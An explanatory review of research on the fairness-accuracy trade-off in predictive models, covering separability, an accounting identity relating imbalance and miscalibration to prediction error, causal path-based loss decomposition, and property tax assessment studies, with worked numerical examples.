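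### How separable the labels are

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* traces the conflict with equal opportunity to a difference in "separability", meaning how well the features distinguish a group's positives from its negatives. It measures separability by Chernoff information, a quantity from information theory. Let P₀(x) be the share of a group's negatives who have features x, and P₁(x) the share of its positives who do. Then

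C = −log min { Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u }, where the sum runs over all x and the minimum over u between 0 and 1

If positives and negatives have the same mix of features, the sum is 1 for every u, and C is zero. The less the two classes overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger C. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best classifier's error rate is at most e^(−C).

In the example with steady jobs, the minimum is at u = 1/2. The sum for group A is √(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so C is 0.51. For group B, the sum is 0.92 and C is 0.09. The corresponding bounds on the error rates, 0.60 and 0.92, are far above the true rates of 0.10 and 0.30. Chernoff information ranks the two groups correctly but is a poor estimate of how many errors a classifier will make.

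The paper assumes correct labels, unlimited data, base rates of one half and a separate rule for each group. Under these assumptions, it proves that if the groups are equally separable, their best classifiers also satisfy equal opportunity. If one group is less separable, their best classifiers violate equal opportunity, and equalizing the groups moves at least one of them away from its best classifier. Because the theorem compares exponents like C, not error rates, groups with equal separability may still have slightly different true positive rates.

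The paper's main example uses exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In the unprivileged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Separability here is the squared distance between a group's two averages divided by eight, which is 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the unprivileged group. Each group's best cut-off is halfway between its averages, at 2 and 2.5 respectively. The paper prints 1.5 instead of 2.5, apparently by mistake. The bell curves give the following percentages.

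| Rule | Cut-offs, privileged and unprivileged | Qualified people missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each group | 2 and 2.5 | 2.3 and 6.7 | 97.7 and 93.3 |
| Raise the privileged group's cut-off | 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 96.3 and 93.3 |
| Lower the unprivileged group's cut-off | 2 and 2 | 2.3 and 2.3 | 97.7 and 90.9 |

Equal opportunity requires a common cut-off here, because qualified people have the same scores in both groups. Raising the privileged group's cut-off loses less accuracy, but it rejects qualified people who would otherwise have passed. Lowering the unprivileged group's cut-off avoids that but admits more unqualified people from that group.

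### A population without the trade-off

The paper then constructs a population on which the last rule in the table is both fair and as accurate as possible. Suppose that unqualified people in the unprivileged group scored 0 on average instead of 1. The best cut-off for the group would then be 2, and equal opportunity would hold. The same classifier's accuracy for this group would rise from 90.9% to 97.7% because the population had changed.

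The general construction replaces P₀ with a distribution proportional to P₀^(1−w) · P₁^w. In the example, setting w to −1/3 moves the average from 1 to 0. The paper proves that a suitable w always exists. It also suggests that the resulting distributions might describe people's true abilities, which the recorded features show less clearly for the unprivileged group.

However, the fair rule is optimal on more than one population, and the data do not determine which one to use. The paper recommends the one closest to the observed data. Among pairs of bell curves with the same width as the originals, the closest pair has averages of 0.5 and 3.5, whose midpoint is also 2. On that population the rule is as accurate as possible, but it misses 6.7% of qualified people in the unprivileged group and only 2.3% in the privileged group, so it no longer satisfies equal opportunity. The paper's own choice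 instead leaves qualified people's scores unchanged and lowers those of unqualified people, which is hard to interpret as undoing a disadvantage.

New features can reduce the trade-off in the actual population. The paper proves that a feature increases a group's separability exactly when it adds information about the label that the existing features lack. In the example, the examiner gives the unprivileged group a second test, on which qualified people score an average of one standard deviation higher than unqualified people. Separability rises from 1.125 to 1.25. The group's best accuracy rises from 93.3% to 94.3%, and its accuracy under equal opportunity rises from 90.9% to 92.7%. The accuracy lost to the constraint therefore falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6. Eliminating the loss would require a second test that separates qualified from unqualified people by about 2.6 standard deviations.

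### An accounting identity for unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, relate accuracy to two kinds of unfairness at once. They study risk scores, which estimate each person's probability of a positive label. They assume the scores are globally calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 across both groups combined have a positive label.

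One kind of unfairness is imbalance, where people with the same outcome receive different average scores depending on their group. The other is miscalibration within groups, where people with the same score have different chances of a positive label. Let Z be the score, Y the label, and G a variable that is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Elzayn and Goldin average each kind over the population, giving most weight to outcomes or scores that are common and include many people from both groups. These averages equal two covariances:

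imbalance = E[Cov(Z, G | Y)]

miscalibration = E[Cov(Y, G | Z)]

The derivation repeatedly uses the law of total covariance. If people are grouped by some third characteristic, the covariance of two quantities equals their average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of their group averages.

1. Splitting Cov(Y, G) by score gives miscalibration + Cov(Z, G), because global calibration makes the average label at each score equal to the score.
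2. Splitting Cov(Z, G) by label gives imbalance + m · Cov(Y, G), where m is the average score of positives minus the average score of negatives.
3. Together, these give imbalance + miscalibration = (1 − m) · Cov(Y, G).
4. Calibration also makes m equal to Var(Z)/Var(Y), and the mean squared error equal to Var(Y) − Var(Z). So 1 − m is the squared error divided by Var(Y).
5. Cov(Y, G) is Var(Y) times the difference between group A's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. Var(Y) cancels.

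The result is

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. Suppose group A makes up 60% of the people who repay and 40% of those who default, a difference of 0.2. If the squared error is 0.15, the budget is 0.03. Reducing the error to 0.10 reduces the budget to 0.02. The population determines the difference in shares, so a developer can shrink the budget only by predicting more accurately.

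The lender's stronger and weaker applicants also have a difference of 0.2. The table compares three calibrated scores for them.

| Score | Squared error | Imbalance among repayers | Imbalance among defaulters | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 for the stronger type, 0.3 for the weaker | 0.19 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

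Giving everyone the same score removes all imbalance. But a score of 0.5 now means a 60% chance of repaying in group A and a 40% chance in group B. The unfairness has moved from imbalance to miscalibration, and it has grown because the score is less accurate. The identity also implies the impossibility result that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published in 2016. If both kinds of imbalance and all miscalibration are zero, either prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

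Elzayn and Goldin's conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements, not substitutes, holds for the total unfairness they define, but that total leaves out some of what people mean by fairness. It excludes demographic parity, and it lets unfairness in one direction cancel unfairness in the other. In the example with equal base rates and steady jobs, calibrated scores average 0.82 for group A's repayers and 0.58 for group B's. Among defaulters, the averages are 0.18 and 0.42. These imbalances contribute +0.03 and −0.03, so the total is zero even though the features distinguish repayers from defaulters much less well in group B. Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity describes such offsets but does not justify them.

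### What fairness methods did to the total

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank opened a new account. They trained four kinds of model, including logistic regression and random forests, on progressively more features, leaving out the group attribute, and then recalibrated the scores. As they added features, squared error and total unfairness fell together, close to the predicted line.

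This agreement mainly shows that recalibration worked and the estimates were accurate, because the identity must hold for any calibrated score. How the total was divided was not fixed in advance. It changed as the models gained features, and sometimes a component reversed direction.

A second experiment applied fairness methods from two widely used software libraries, along with a logistic regression that penalized imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased total unfairness. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, imbalance fell and miscalibration grew. When they penalized only the imbalance among positives, which corresponds to equal opportunity, the imbalance among negatives also improved on some data sets. On COMPAS, the imbalance among negatives moved the other way until its sign flipped.

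A developer may still have good reason to reduce one kind of unfairness even if that increases another. If a hospital cares mostly about patients who are ill, it might accept some miscalibration to make their scores equal across groups. But a method that narrows the gap in one measure may have widened a gap that nobody measured.

The identity is looser when the outcome is a quantity rather than a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give an example where the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's input shows only whether it lies in the upper or lower half, so the model predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, group and outcome are unrelated. People with the same prediction then have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome receive the same prediction. Neither kind of unfairness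 exists, even though the groups' outcomes differ greatly and the predictions are far from perfect.

### Dividing the cost among causal paths

A developer who accepts some loss of accuracy may want to know which part of a fairness requirement causes it. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) divides the loss among the direct, indirect and spurious paths between group and outcome. Plečko also used these paths to analyse language models.

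The fair predictor for a set of paths is the most accurate one that removes the effects along those paths and keeps the effects along the others at their real strength. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in prediction error when the developer removes the effect along one more path. Adding these increases from no constraint to full constraint gives the total excess loss, since the intermediate errors cancel.

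Suppose a firm predicts salaries from sex and experience. Half its employees are men, and they have two more years of experience on average. Each year adds $2,000 to pay. Men also earn $4,000 more than women with the same experience. Experience varies within each sex with a standard deviation of one year, and other influences on pay have a standard deviation of $3,000. If the predictor must be a weighted sum of sex and experience plus a constant, the results in thousands of dollars are:

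| Path removed | Mean squared error | Gap in predicted pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 |
| Direct (sex to pay) | 13 | 4 |
| Indirect (sex to experience to pay) | 17 | 4 |
| Both | 29 | 0 |

Removing the direct path adds 4 to the loss if the firm does it first and 12 if it has already removed the indirect path. Removing the indirect path adds 8 if done first and 16 if done second. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all orders, which again gives the Shapley value. The average added loss is 8 for the direct path and 12 for the indirect one. Each path accounts for $4,000 of the gap, so removing the direct path reduces the disparity more for each unit of added loss. Plečko and Bareinboim call this ratio of reduced disparity to added loss the causal fairness/utility ratio.

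They applied the method to three data sets, training neural networks to approximate the fair predictors. One task was to predict the salaries of government employees from 2018 US census data. Removing the indirect path, which runs through family status, education and work, increased the error most. Removing either the direct or the indirect path substantially narrowed the gap between men and women, but removing the direct path narrowed it most relative to the error added.

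On COMPAS, removing the indirect path, through criminal history and the current charge, reduced a standard measure of ranking ability by about 12% and the racial disparity by 5%. Removing the spurious path, through age and gender, reduced them by 6% and 3%. Removing the direct path had little effect on either. On a data set about credit-card defaults, removing the direct and spurious paths between sex and default had almost no effect on accuracy or disparity, because the effects along those paths were already close to zero.

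Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal viewpoint, fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They suggest that studies which find no tension often use equalized odds, which permits a perfect predictor and may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly where prediction is good. Their own requirement is much stricter, since it allows no effect of sex along any path. A predictor of pay that meets it cannot fully use experience, even though experience does predict pay.

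This is why the division by path is useful in law. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may sometimes defend a practice that disadvantages one group if it shows that the business needs the practice. The firm might have to remove the direct effect of sex but be allowed to keep the effect of experience. Its loss would then be 4 instead of 20.

Biased labels can exaggerate the accuracy lost to fairness here too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that rearrest records magnify racial disparities, so some of the apparent loss on COMPAS may not be real.

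### Adding information to property tax assessments

Theory alone cannot determine how large the remaining trade-off is in practice. In 2021, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported that it was negligible in the public-policy problems they studied, a finding that Plečko and Bareinboim cite as evidence against the usual view. The more recent and much larger property tax study by Smith and colleagues tests what happens when better information improves a model without fairness constraints.

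US counties tax a home in proportion to its assessed value, which should match its market price. Most assessors have little information about individual homes, so their estimates tend towards the local average. This overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. Between 2018 and 2023, assessments were regressive in this sense in 98% of counties.

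Smith and colleagues used sales of single-family homes in 2,844 counties. They trained a model for each county on earlier sales and tested it on sales from the most recent year. In one experiment, they compared a simple linear model that used three property characteristics, such as floor area and year of construction, with a model that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of these.

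Such sparse models may be worse than what assessors already use, so another experiment started from existing assessments. The researchers trained random forests to predict sale prices from the current assessment and the date of sale, then added census data about the neighbourhood, including income, education and unemployment. They excluded states that cap annual increases in assessments. Of the remaining 1,619 counties, 238 showed significant changes in both accuracy and fairness. Both improved in 229 of these counties and moved in opposite directions in the other nine.

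The table shows the changes in five counties. The fairness measure is the price-related differential, which is the average ratio of assessment to price divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. For example, if a $100,000 home is assessed at $110,000 and a $300,000 home at $270,000, the result is 1.00/0.95, or 1.05. Anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

| County | Change in average error (percentage points) | Change in price-related differential |
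|---|---|---|
| Rankin, Mississippi | −4.8 | −0.035 |
| Franklin, Ohio | −4.4 | −0.016 |
| Hudson, New Jersey | −2.5 | −0.015 |
| Mesa, Colorado | −2.3 | −0.012 |
| Queens, New York | −0.9 | +0.003 |

In Queens, data from another source made assessments more accurate on average but shifted the tax burden slightly towards cheaper homes. Washington, DC, and King County, which includes Seattle, were also among the nine. Smith and colleagues found nothing that clearly distinguished these counties from the rest, and some of the trade-offs may be statistical noise.

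Homes that sell may also differ from those that do not. When the researchers reweighted ten counties to correct for this, most results held, but Rankin's gain in accuracy shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer significant.

### Why the two goals coincided

The fairness measure itself explains part of the agreement. Another of the study's measures, the log coefficient, records how the ratio of assessment to price changes as the price rises. If s is the logarithm of the price and ŝ the logarithm of the assessment, it equals

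Cov(ŝ, s) / Var(s) − 1

A coefficient of zero means the tax is proportional, and a negative coefficient means it is regressive. If the assessments are calibrated on this scale, the covariance equals Var(ŝ) and the mean squared error equals Var(s) − Var(ŝ), so the coefficient is minus the mean squared error divided by Var(s). A model that fails to explain 30% of the variation in log prices has a coefficient of −0.3, so a home worth 10% more has an assessment ratio about 3% lower. Making a calibrated model more accurate therefore also makes the tax fairer.

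Smith and colleagues show that accuracy and fairness can diverge when assessments are not perfectly calibrated, and real assessments are not. A new model can reduce squared error and still be more regressive if its predictions are much less spread out than the old model's. Census data usually increased the spread by lowering assessments for cheap homes and raising them for expensive ones.

Using census data also tended to reduce assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and improved accuracy there slightly more than elsewhere. The study had no data on individual owners' race, so the owners who benefited may not have been Black. Sale prices in these neighbourhoods may be too low because of discrimination, and a model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce that bias. Smith and colleagues argue that assessments closer to those prices would still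 reduce the excess tax that many Black homeowners pay.

Correcting errors for only some people can make a system more accurate but less fair. Homeowners who think their property tax assessment is too high can appeal, and a successful appeal usually makes the assessment more accurate. But in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. Such appeals correct the assessments of overvalued expensive homes but leave most overvalued cheap homes uncorrected, so assessments can become more regressive even as they become more accurate.
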